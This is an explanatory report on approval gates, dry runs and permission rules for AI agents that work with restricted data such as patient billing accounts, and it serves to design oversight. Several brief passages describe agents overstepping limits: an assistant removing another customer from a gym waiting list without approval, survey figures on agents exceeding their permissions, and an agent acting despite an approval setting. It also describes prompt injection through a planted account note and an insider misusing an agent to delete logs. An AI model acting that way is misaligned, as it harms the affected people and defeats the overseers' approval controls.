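# Human approval and dry runs before AI agents act on restricted data

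## What approval gates and dry runs are

At an approval gate, the software holds an AI agent's action until an authorised person allows or refuses it. In a dry run, the agent works through its task while the software withholds some or all of the effects so that people can inspect them first. Organisations use both when they let agents work with records they have a duty to protect, such as patient files, student records or payroll.

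The harm can be minor. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had reserved gym classes in Australia further ahead than the booking system permitted and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, says the user never explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. A gate on changes to other people's bookings would have made the agent wait for approval before removing the customer. A dry run would have listed the removal alongside the reservations, where the user might have noticed it. Both safeguards depend on the software identifying that the action would remove another customer, which it might not do.

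### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools. It is built around a large language model, which by itself can only produce text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name, such as a program that queries a database or sends an email. A tool call is one such request with its exact arguments, for example the account number to look up, or the address and wording of the email.

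*How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The deploying organisation's software sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The software runs the operation, then sends the model the conversation so far plus the result. This loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

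An approval gate goes at the point in each round when the call exists as text but has not yet run.

Some tools, including web search and a code runner, run on Anthropic's own servers. An approval gate in the customer's software usually can't stop calls to these tools, because they have finished by the time the software receives a record of them. An organisation that wants a person to approve these calls beforehand has to leave the tool switched off or build its own version.

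### A billing agent

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's billing office runs an agent that finds and corrects duplicate charges on patient accounts, then sends an insurer only the totals, with no names or account numbers. Each run makes 60 tool calls: 50 reads of patient accounts, 8 corrections, 1 export that writes the totals to a file, and 1 message that sends the file to the insurer. At 20 runs a day, the agent makes 1,200 tool calls, of which 1,000 are reads.

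### What makes data restricted

Most large organisations sort their data into classes and set handling rules for each. The University of Central Florida's *Data Classification and Protection* (2007, current version in force since 2021) defines three. The top class, "Highly Restricted", covers data that laws, regulations, contracts or policies strictly control. Losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of this data could significantly damage the university's mission, safety, finances or reputation. Examples include patient records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and a person's name together with a social security number or bank account number. The next class, "Restricted", includes grades and transcripts. The lowest class covers data the university could publish without expecting harm, which at this public university includes employees' rates of pay.

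A payroll file contains more than one class of data, since the salary column is public and the bank details are not. Illinois State University's rule is to handle such a document according to the most sensitive data in it. The same rule makes sense for an agent's working memory. Once it contains one patient's account, the whole conversation should get the same protection as a patient record.

Class names are not consistent across institutions. In the University at Buffalo's *Data Risk Classification Policy* (2010), "Restricted" is the top class, and student records fall into a middle class called "Private". A workable definition of restricted data across institutions is data in an organisation's most protected classes, whose disclosure, change or loss would do serious harm or break a law or contract. Data in both of Central Florida's upper classes meets this definition.

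The hospital's accounts count as protected health information too, even where they hold no diagnosis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020), which defines HIPAA's terms, includes information about payment for a person's care if it identifies the person or could reasonably be used to. The totals for the insurer fall outside the definition as long as nobody could trace them back to a patient, but a file that still had its account numbers would be covered.

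Institutions disagree on whether agents should touch such data at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, would keep agents away from the university's highest class of data and would open student records only to agents that retain no copies. The University of Central Florida may approve an AI tool even for highly restricted data, given a suitable contract and a completed risk assessment. The billing agent could satisfy Central Florida's conditions, but it plainly goes against the six agencies' advice. Anyone designing a gate for patient records has usually already decided to use an agent on them,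 so the gate has to be judged as a safeguard on a use that cautious authorities would have avoided.

### Four effects of an action

A tool call can do four different things to data.

- **Reading** brings a record into the agent's working memory.
- **Changing** alters a record or adds one.
- **Disclosing** puts information within reach of people or companies who did not have it.
- **Deleting** removes a record.

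These line up fairly well with the harms in Central Florida's test. Disclosure costs confidentiality, a wrong change costs integrity, and deletion costs availability. One call can have several effects at once, and the name of the tool is a poor guide to which. The billing agent's calls sort out like this:

| Tool call | Per run | Per day | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a patient account | 50 | 1,000 | Reading, and disclosing if an outside company runs the model |
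| Correct a duplicate charge | 8 | 160 | Changing |
| Export the totals | 1 | 20 | Changing (a new file), and disclosing if outsiders can open it |
| Message the insurer | 1 | 20 | Disclosing |

No step in the run should delete anything. If an agent deleted the second charge in all eight cases instead of reversing it, the office might not find out until an auditor asked for the history.

Reading, the effect in the first row, can do harm, though people tend to think of it as harmless. Common tooling encourages that assumption. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, defines labels that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether a repeated call is safe and whether it deals with outside parties. In its example, software can skip the confirmation dialog for a tool labeled read-only. That is sensible for a weather lookup,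 but for a patient account it ignores where the record goes next. As of March 2026, no label marked tools that read private data, though several related proposals were open.

A record that an agent reads is copied to at least one new place and often three. It enters the model's context, the text that the model works from. It probably enters a log as well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend recording the results of tool calls in human-readable form, which is good practice for tracing errors but also creates another copy of the patient's account that anyone with access to the logs can read. Unless the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the record also goes to the supplier's servers.

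Each new message to the model repeats the conversation so far. If the billing agent makes its 60 calls one at a time and nothing trims the history, the first account it reads is sent to the supplier 60 times.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations this is a disclosure, which means any release, transfer or provision of access outside the organisation that holds the information, but it can be lawful. The US health department's 2016 guidance, as quoted in Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), treats a cloud company that processes electronic patient data for a hospital as a "business associate", which makes the company itself subject to HIPAA's rules. A company that runs a model over patient accounts would seem to fit that description. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* advises staff to avoid giving sensitive data to agents that aren't covered by a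 business associate agreement or another university-approved assessment.

The timing of the gate matters. If the hospital puts its only gate on the message to the insurer, a person will carefully check a file of totals after 50 complete accounts have already left the hospital.

### What a gate adds

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for one of the company's toolkits for building agents, describes how software holds a tool call for approval. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only when the call's arguments meet a condition. An email tool, for example, could require approval only when the recipient is outside the hospital. The software checks this rule just before each call executes. If the call needs approval and no decision is on file, the software records it as pending instead of running it, pauses the run at the end of that turn and returns all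 pending calls together. A person approves or rejects each one, and the run resumes from where it stopped. After a rejection, the model receives a short text instead of a result and can try something else.

The person who decides is called the reviewer. A reviewer can also approve a tool for the rest of the run. The reviewer would then check the billing agent's first correction but not the other seven, if they came later. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar flow in another toolkit, where a call that is neither allowed in advance nor trusted goes to a person, and the software cancels it if the person declines.

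A gate in this sense differs from an agent that merely tends to ask. Wharton notes that some products sold as having a "human in the loop" let the model itself decide which actions need consent, and considers this insufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk. If the model misjudges an action, it may well misjudge the need to ask about it too. With a real gate, people settle the rule beforehand and the software applies it whatever the model produces. (Which actions the rule should cover is a separate and harder problem.)

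A gate contributes only a person's judgement and does nothing to inform it. In OpenAI's sample program, the reviewer sees the agent's name, the tool's name, the arguments and a yes-or-no question. For the billing agent, the arguments might be an account number, a charge code and an amount. Nobody could tell from these whether the charge is a duplicate or is for a second, genuine blood test on the same day.

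An approval gate can also create another copy of restricted data. A run that waits overnight for an answer has to be stored, and OpenAI warns developers to treat the application data inside a saved run as persisted data. If that data includes patient accounts, the saved run needs protection too.

### What a dry run adds

A dry run shows all of the agent's planned actions together before any are carried out, which a bare gate does not. In a dry run of the billing task, the agent reads the 50 accounts and works out its corrections, but the software only records the 8 changes, the file and the message in a list called a preview. The office can then see each pair of charges side by side, check the totals against the corrections and read the message before it goes to the insurer. A mistake that is invisible in a single call, such as reversing the same charge twice, may be obvious in the list.

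But a preview doesn't change the outcome if nobody reads it or if the real run starts regardless. Dry runs and approval gates therefore work best together. In an example from the Model Context Protocol maintainers, an agent is cleaning up old files, and the software lists what the agent is about to delete and then waits for confirmation. Stanford University recommends asking for confirmation before external actions and using dry-run modes where the product has them.

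Dry runs have two limits. First, most withhold changes and messages but still read the real accounts, because otherwise there would be nothing to preview. (Others use a test environment or invented data.) A dry run on real accounts therefore discloses as much to the model's supplier as the real run does, and doing both discloses it twice. Second, a model given the same instructions twice may act differently, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors point out, so a clean preview is good evidence about the actions it shows but weaker evidence about what a fresh run will do an hour later.

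### What neither one limits

If the billing agent works under the login of a clerk who can delete accounts, the agent can delete them too, even if the hospital gates the correction tool and previews every run. Stanford University warns that agents often inherit their users' permissions this way, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

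The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. With a gate on patching, a reviewer would have seen a legitimate patch. Only a gate on deleting the logs would have helped, and the designers would have had to foresee the need for it.

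Text inside the data can have the same effect as the insider's request. Models follow instructions they find in documents and cannot reliably tell them from the user's, so a sentence planted in the notes field of a patient account could get the billing agent to use a tool that nobody thought to gate. The gate also cannot rely on a tool's description. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that an untrusted supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and they leave firm guarantees to network controls and sandboxes (isolated environments for running software).

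The hospital can remove permissions the agent doesn't need by giving it its own account, which can read billing records, write only to the charge lines and send mail only to the insurer's address. The agent could still reverse eight genuine charges, and no permission setting will prevent that error, because correcting charges is the agent's job.

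## Deciding which actions need approval, and whose

Even with only the permissions its job requires, the billing agent can read accounts, correct charges and write to the insurer. The hospital has to decide which of these actions can run without approval, which need a person's approval and which the software should block. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want system designers or operators, never the agent, to make that decision and to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they leave the details open.

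### A procedure for each kind of call

One way to fill in the details is to put every kind of call through the same five steps.

1. Classify the data. A call takes the class of the most sensitive data in the agent's working memory, even if its arguments look harmless, because anything in memory can end up in the arguments.
2. Name the effect: reading, changing, disclosing or deleting.
3. Ask whether the organisation can undo the effect, and for how long.
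4. Check the destination. Find out whose systems will hold the data afterwards, and whether the organisation accepts them for data of this class.
5. Allow, ask or forbid. Forbid a call if the task doesn't need it, if the destination is unacceptable or if the user has no right to the data. Ask if the call is necessary but a mistake would be serious or permanent. Allow the rest and log it.

An allow rule is a standing permission for a class of calls to run without individual approval. It is also an approval, given in advance by someone who has not seen the calls.

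The software must also apply the rules in a set order. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, put deny rules first, then allow rules, and send any call that matches neither to a person. The order matters when a call matches both a deny rule and an allow rule. Suppose the hospital allows messages to the insurer but forbids messages that contain account numbers. If the software checked the allow rule first, it would send the insurer a message containing an account number.

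Some calls may match no rule, for example because a new tool arrived before anyone had written a rule for it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends refusing by default when an action has no established policy or when reviewers can't be reached. Refusing is safer at night, but during office hours asking for approval is probably more useful because the request shows the office that a rule is missing.

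Dayos, a company that automates business software, did a similar exercise for its own IT help desk, and IMDA includes it as a case study. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets, access requests and other simple tickets, which make up 60% of the total. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the last 10%, which includes security changes.

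These categories correspond to allow, ask and forbid, though the percentages come from an IT help desk and would differ for a billing office. Dayos also treats access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful for restricted data. An administrator can withdraw access to patient accounts in seconds, but the person may already have read them.

### What the hospital can and cannot undo

Suppose the agent reverses a genuine charge for a blood test. If the billing system has kept the original entry, a clerk can restore the charge. If the agent sends the account to the wrong insurer, restoring the hospital's records won't help, because they never changed. The insurer now has a copy on a computer the hospital doesn't control, and may have read it, forwarded it or backed it up. Even if a contract obliges the insurer to delete it, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone, and anyone who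 read it may still remember what it said.

IMDA points out that changes become hard to reverse once they trigger further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. For the billing office, this happens when the insurer acts on the totals, so a person should check the eight corrections before the message goes out.

The table below shows the procedure's results for the hospital. Every row counts as patient data because the agent has patient accounts in its memory from the first read on.

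| Call | Effect | Can the hospital undo it? | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one of the run's 50 accounts | Reading, disclosing | No | The model's supplier, under contract | Allow |
| Read any further account | Reading, disclosing | No | The model's supplier, under contract | Ask |
| Correct a duplicate charge | Changing | Yes, until others act on the new balance | Billing system | Ask, all eight together |
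| Export the totals | Changing | Yes, by deleting the file | Internal folder | Allow |
| Send the totals to the insurer | Disclosing | No | The insurer's registered address | Ask |
| Send anything to another address | Disclosing | No | Unknown | Forbid |
| Delete a charge or a log entry | Deleting | Only from a backup, if one exists | Billing system | Forbid |

A normal run then produces two approval requests, one for the corrections and one for the message. This adds up to 40 requests a day out of 1,200 calls.

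The hospital allows the read in the first row, even though it permanently discloses the account to the model's supplier, because it accepted that disclosure when it signed the supplier's contract. A reviewer would see only an account number in the read request and have no grounds for refusing it. The message to the insurer is different because the model writes a new one each time. If a program could verify that the file and the message held only totals, the hospital might reasonably allow that call too.

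### What can trigger a request

Each decision in the table depends on something the software can check when the agent makes the call. Designers can choose from several such triggers, and most systems will need more than one.

If the agent asks for approval before every call, nobody has to classify the calls, and none can skip approval because it was mislabeled. But the billing office would get 1,200 requests a day, 1,000 of them for reads. Huang and Zhou warn that people who get too many prompts approve them by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. Asking every time makes more sense for the first few runs of a new agent, or for someone whose agent makes three calls a week.

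A list of tools that need approval is easy to write and enforce. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, reads files without approval but needs it to edit them, run commands or fetch something from the network. An approval to edit lasts for the session, while an approval to run a command can last for the whole project. These defaults suit source code better than patient accounts, where even reading is a risk. A list also can't distinguish between uses of the same tool, such as emailing a colleague and emailing a stranger, which differ only in the tool call's arguments. An agent that controls a web browser may do everything through one tool.

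Data labels are a more direct guide to possible harm. The software requires approval for any call that involves a record marked as restricted, whatever the tool. This works only as well as the labelling, and a free-text notes field can hold a diagnosis that nobody has labelled. After the agent accesses its first patient account, every later call in the run also carries the restricted label, so the office again has to approve nearly everything.

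Limits on amounts and row counts catch mistakes of scale. Stanford University lists bulk edits, mass emails and large data pulls among the ways an agent can magnify an error. A cap of 50 accounts per run would stop a badly written search from returning 5,000. But small actions add up. With a limit of $50 per correction, the agent could still change up to $8,000 a day over 160 corrections without anyone reviewing them, so the hospital would need a daily limit as well.

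Checking the destination is easy, because software can compare an address with a list exactly, and it targets the one effect that the hospital can never reverse. But it doesn't check the content, so a message to the correct insurer can still contain another patient's account.

Allow rules can also match more than the people who wrote them intended. In Tencent's example, a developer has given standing approval to a command that fetches a documentation page. A later command fetches the same page and then writes an unexpected file. A rule that checked only the address would allow the second command, but CodeBuddy can require new approval for it.

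An agent's own uncertainty is the least reliable trigger for requesting approval, though it can catch problems that no rule anticipates, such as two identical charges that might be for two real blood tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want agents to stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain, but they also explain that developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for approval, and neither will one that is following an instruction planted in a document. Agents should therefore request approval whenever a rule requires it, however confident they are, and also when they are unsure.

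Some risks come from a combination of properties, so a trigger based on any one of them would miss the risk. AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, applies a "rule of 2" that began in browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes uncontrolled input, it has access to sensitive information, and it takes actions automatically.

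The billing agent would do all three if the hospital removed its approval gates, because the notes on an account may include text from outside the hospital. Under this rule, the hospital must therefore have a person approve the corrections as well as the message. If it instead kept the notes away from the agent and made sure the agent's other inputs were trustworthy, small corrections might go through without an approval request. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity, with data protection duties applying in addition.

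### Who should approve

The agent's user is the obvious person to ask for approval, because they know what they wanted and are usually at the screen. A billing clerk, for example, is probably the best available judge of eight suspected duplicates. But users are a weaker check on their own mistakes and no check on their own dishonesty. The malicious insider who had an agent wipe the firewall logs would have approved the deletion.

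The data owner is the person or office responsible for a set of data, here perhaps the head of patient accounts. The owner can judge whether the insurer should receive this kind of file at all, but doesn't know whether a particular patient had one blood test or two, and is unlikely to have time for 40 requests a day. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, which sets out the university's risk levels for AI systems, requires staff to keep the data owner informed of the proposed use of a high-risk system and of material changes. This suggests a workable division of labour in which the owner approves the rules on data, destinations and limits, and somebody closer to the work approves the agent's individual actions.

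A second approver makes sense where one person's error or bad faith could do great harm. The AEPD suggests double verification by different people, the "four eyes" principle, for automated processes that greatly affect people's rights and freedoms. Double verification roughly doubles the labour, so the hospital might reserve it for a new destination or a bulk export of accounts. The choice of approver can also vary with the risk. At Dayos, the person who asked for a password reset confirms it, while a fix to a connected system needs a qualified engineer.

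The person who approves an action must also be able to refuse it. The AEPD recommends examining whether reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, the training to evaluate it, independence from pressure, and enough information and time for each decision. A clerk whose manager questions every refusal is not independent in practice.

Approvers can't grant access that they don't have. They decide whether the agent should use a permission now. The system holding the data checks an identity against its access rules to determine whether that permission exists. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* applies the same principle to staff, who must not let an agent take actions that they have no authority to take themselves.

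The difference matters most when the agent has wider access than its user. Stanford notes that agents built into internal workflows often run under departmental credentials with elevated privileges. Suppose a billing agent can open every account, but clerks may not open those of hospital employees. A clerk asks the agent to look up a colleague, and the software prompts the clerk to approve the read. If that approval were the only check, the clerk could grant themselves access that the hospital had refused. The software should therefore check both the clerk's rights and the agent's, and block the call before requesting approval if either lacks access. A clerk who needs the account has to get access from the data owner first.

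### What institutions prescribe

Stanford wants a person to approve any message to outsiders, any change to permissions, and any "publishing, spending, deletions, deployments, and system-of-record updates". The billing agent's message goes to an outsider and its corrections update a system of record, so both would need approval. Reads are not on the list because Stanford controls them through data agreements and least-privilege access. Stanford also advises staff to use dry-run modes in a test environment or sandbox, and to start with small batches before scaling up.

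The University of Vermont (UVM) uses broader wording. *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* forbids "any unsupervised actions involving sensitive data, financial actions, or system changes". Taken literally, that includes reading a patient account. But supervision can mean watching an agent work rather than approving each call. The companion guidance reserves approval for weightier steps: "Review and approve important actions before they occur." UVM counts data changes, external communications, financial or operational actions and system changes as high-impact. Both pages are early releases, and UVM may still revise them.

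The University of St. Thomas starts from what the AI system can do. University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) has four levels:

| Tier | Human approval level | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Informational AI | Read only, recommendations | Light governance |
| 2: Assisted Enterprise AI | Recommendations, human approval required | Information access governance |
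| 3: Agentic Operational AI | Human approval required, limited autonomous actions | Action governance |
| 4: Autonomous Institutional AI | Autonomous actions | Action governance and executive review |

The billing agent belongs in the third tier, where some actions need approval and others don't. In the fourth tier, systems act autonomously, and executives review the system as a whole instead of approving each action. The most powerful systems may therefore need fewer approvals for individual actions than less powerful ones. That is defensible if the executive review is thorough, but Dayos does the reverse and keeps the agent away from the riskiest work. University of St. Thomas also warns that a product can change tier when its supplier or the university enables new features, so approval rules designed for an earlier version may no longer fit.

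Some institutions rule out certain agent actions even when a person approves them. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in clinical, HR, finance or research systems. An agent that worked through a clerk's logged-in billing session would break this rule even if the clerk approved every click. Under the same guidance, units that want to automate work with restricted or confidential data should pursue a documented review before deployment.

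Government guidance from 2026 mostly ties approval to impact. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without human approval. They suggest checkpoints where errors could do serious harm, such as system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records, and advise quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In July, the Australian agency alone (ASD, 2026) recommended approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", which could include reading patient data. In August, after the gym-booking incident, it went further, recommending that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where third-party services are involved. That advice was for individuals, who have far fewer actions to approve than a billing office.

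IMDA and the AEPD both list the same four occasions for approval: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as sending communications or making payments, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. Both illustrate unusual behaviour with a delivery route twice as long as the median, so the lists probably share an origin, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

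### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and HIPAA are the laws most likely to come up, and none of them requires a person to approve each action an agent takes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants could well be one, while an agent that corrects duplicate charges probably isn't. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An approval gate can give people some of that control, but a well-placed stop button and a way to reverse the results might also be enough.

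The article requires confirmation before action only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the identification. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes it apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

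Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, protects people from decisions made entirely by software if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, come with safeguards that include the right to have a human intervene. The AEPD stresses that much of what agents do involves no such decision. Reversing a duplicate charge would seldom qualify, but refusing someone treatment over an unpaid bill might. Approval by a person with real authority to refuse can take such a decision out of the fully automated category, but a reflexive click is unlikely to do so.

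The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which limits processing to the data necessary for the purpose. The AEPD's example is an agent that needs to know whether an employee is on a guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. The billing agent's equivalent would be a query that returns charge lines without the clinical notes. An approval gate does not satisfy this duty if the agent has already read more data than it needs.

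HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, in sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d) of the US health privacy regulations, requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule covers billing but exempts some disclosures, including those to a care provider for treatment. The hospital must also identify which staff need access to which kinds of information.

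For routine disclosures, the hospital can rely on standard procedures that limit what it discloses, similar to an allow rule. For other disclosures, it generally has to review each request against criteria it has set. This review is the closest the minimum-necessary rule comes to case-by-case approval, and it doesn't cover the 1,000 account reads that the billing agent makes each day.

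## How often approval is required in practice

The law seldom dictates when a person must approve an agent's action, so organisations make their own rules. Published figures on what they do seem to conflict, partly because people count different things. Under the rules proposed above for the billing agent, 180 of its 1,200 tool calls a day (160 corrections and 20 messages), or 15%, wait for a person's approval. The clerk sees only 40 requests, because each run's corrections arrive together. All 20 runs stop at least once for approval. If every read of a patient account counts as a disclosure to the model's supplier, a person approves 20 of the day's 1,020 disclosures, about 2%.

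The gate rate is the share of tool calls, or of runs, that stop for a person's approval. None of the studies below reports it directly. They instead measure how many products can ask for approval, how many organisations say they require it, how many actions involve a person in some way, and how often users switch the prompts off. Most of the evidence on the last two comes from software development.

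### Products that offer approval

Most agent products can ask the user for approval during a run. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found this feature in 15 of them (71%). Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let users write rules for the agent.

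All 21 systems had at least one of these mechanisms, but Wang and colleagues found no approval step during the run for six of them. Their conclusion that every system keeps people in the security loop is generous, because setting a folder limit in advance doesn't mean a person reviews later tool calls.

Documentation also can't show how a feature behaves. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products themselves in late May and early June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork desktop agent, and OpenAI's ChatGPT chat mode, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex. Four of the five asked the user for permission at least some of the time.

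ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It required explicit approval for every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings for that browser. It used Gmail without approval, although the same access required permission locally.

With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking anyone, and the browser's record of the call marked approval as not required. The only other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require a prompt every time. This case was probably harmless, since a draft is easy to delete, but a hospital that trusted the label would be wrong about which calls its staff see. It should try the setting on a test account before connecting the agent to real ones.

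Wang and colleagues reported that none of the 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but the Claude draft suggests that this finding is out of date. Within about two months of that report, Michael and Roesner saw signs of automated reviewers in both Claude and Codex, although the one in Codex was off by default.

### Organisations that require it

Two surveys from 2026 asked organisations about this directly, and vendors sponsored both. The first is in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Alliance, a non-profit, questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

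The second comes from Zapier, a company that connects business applications and sells a feature that pauses a workflow until a person approves it. Gillespie (2026) reports in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* that a research firm surveyed 518 US directors, vice presidents and top executives for Zapier in the first week of July. All worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI governance policy.

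| Survey | A person reviews most or all actions | A person reviews only riskier actions | No person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 24% | 53% | 13% |
| Gillespie, July 2026 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

(Zapier's 55% combines the 26% who said people approve every action they feasibly can with the 29% who said people approve most.)

The surveys agree closely that roughly one in seven organisations run agents with no approval at all, but they differ on how often the rest require it. The choice of companies probably explains some of the difference, since a firm with a written AI policy is more likely to insist on approval. The wording of the questions may explain more. Zapier asked about "AI-powered" actions, which could include a manager reading a draft that a chatbot wrote, while the Alliance asked about agents. Executives may also describe their company's policy,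 while security staff describe the actual settings. Most organisations seem to require human approval for at least some actions, but it is unclear how many require it for most.

These figures cover only the agents that respondents knew about. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in their systems during the past year. An agent that nobody registered seems unlikely to have a well-designed approval gate.

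The Alliance also asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Among respondents, 38% require human approval for the action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block it automatically. The billing agent might exceed its scope by emailing an address that the hospital never listed, which the rules above forbid outright. A reviewer could still approve that email at the 38% of organisations that require approval, and it would presumably be sent and logged at the 24% that require a log entry.

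Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. This figure comes from a separate survey commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, and its match with the 53% in the table is a coincidence. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another survey in which 39% of respondents said they control sensitive or high-impact agent actions only by logging and monitoring them afterwards.

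In Zapier's survey, regulation or compliance shapes approval rules at 66% of respondents' companies, the ability to undo the action at 52%, and its monetary value or business impact at 49%. About 79% of the executives surveyed would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, but only 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000. Correcting a charge on a patient's account changes a record and also involves money.

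Gillespie adds that companies that approve every action they feasibly can get no better output than those that intervene only when the stakes are high. The article gives no figures comparing their output, so this is the opinion of a company that sells selective approval.

### Actions that involve a person

Counting agents' actions avoids relying on people to remember or interpret a policy. The largest count is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, the company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other organisations' software uses Claude. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

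Claude judged how complex the task was in each call and whether a person was involved, based on the full context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the customers' data, so they validated the method on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it said that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, if a transcript contained a customer's message that the agent was only moderating, Claude could mistake the customer for someone directing the work.

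The researchers therefore treat 73% as an upper bound. If, hypothetically, Claude was wrong about one in five of the calls it thought involved a person, the true share would be 58%.

There is also an error in the other direction, which matters more for approval gates. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see human review in the customer's own software, where a gate normally sits. If a clerk approves nine of the 60 calls in a billing run, Claude might class all 60 as involving a person because the clerk started the run by typing a request, or none of them because a timer started it. So the 73% is useful evidence of how often people are involved in an agent's work in some way, but very weak evidence of how often they approve its actions.

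Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both explanations are plausible, but the company couldn't test the second because it couldn't identify individual users in the API data.

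The sample counts calls instead of deployments, which gives busy agents more weight. The billing agent, which makes 1,200 calls a day, would count 1,200 times as much as an agent that makes one. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Anthropic also classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, giving sending an email to a customer as an example. That figure depends on what counts as irreversible, and it almost certainly leaves out disclosures to the model's supplier. If reading a patient account permanently discloses it to the supplier, then 51 of the billing agent's 60 calls, or 85%, are irreversible.

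Another measure is how many steps an agent takes before it needs a person. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises their results and reports that 68% of the production agents ran for at most ten steps before requiring human intervention. The billing agent makes 50 reads before its first request, so it would have been unusually independent by that standard. However, the intervention need not be an approval, and agents have become much more capable since 2025.

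### How often people switch the prompts off

Users may turn off approval even when the product asks for it and their organisation requires it. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, whose default settings used to require manual approval of each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

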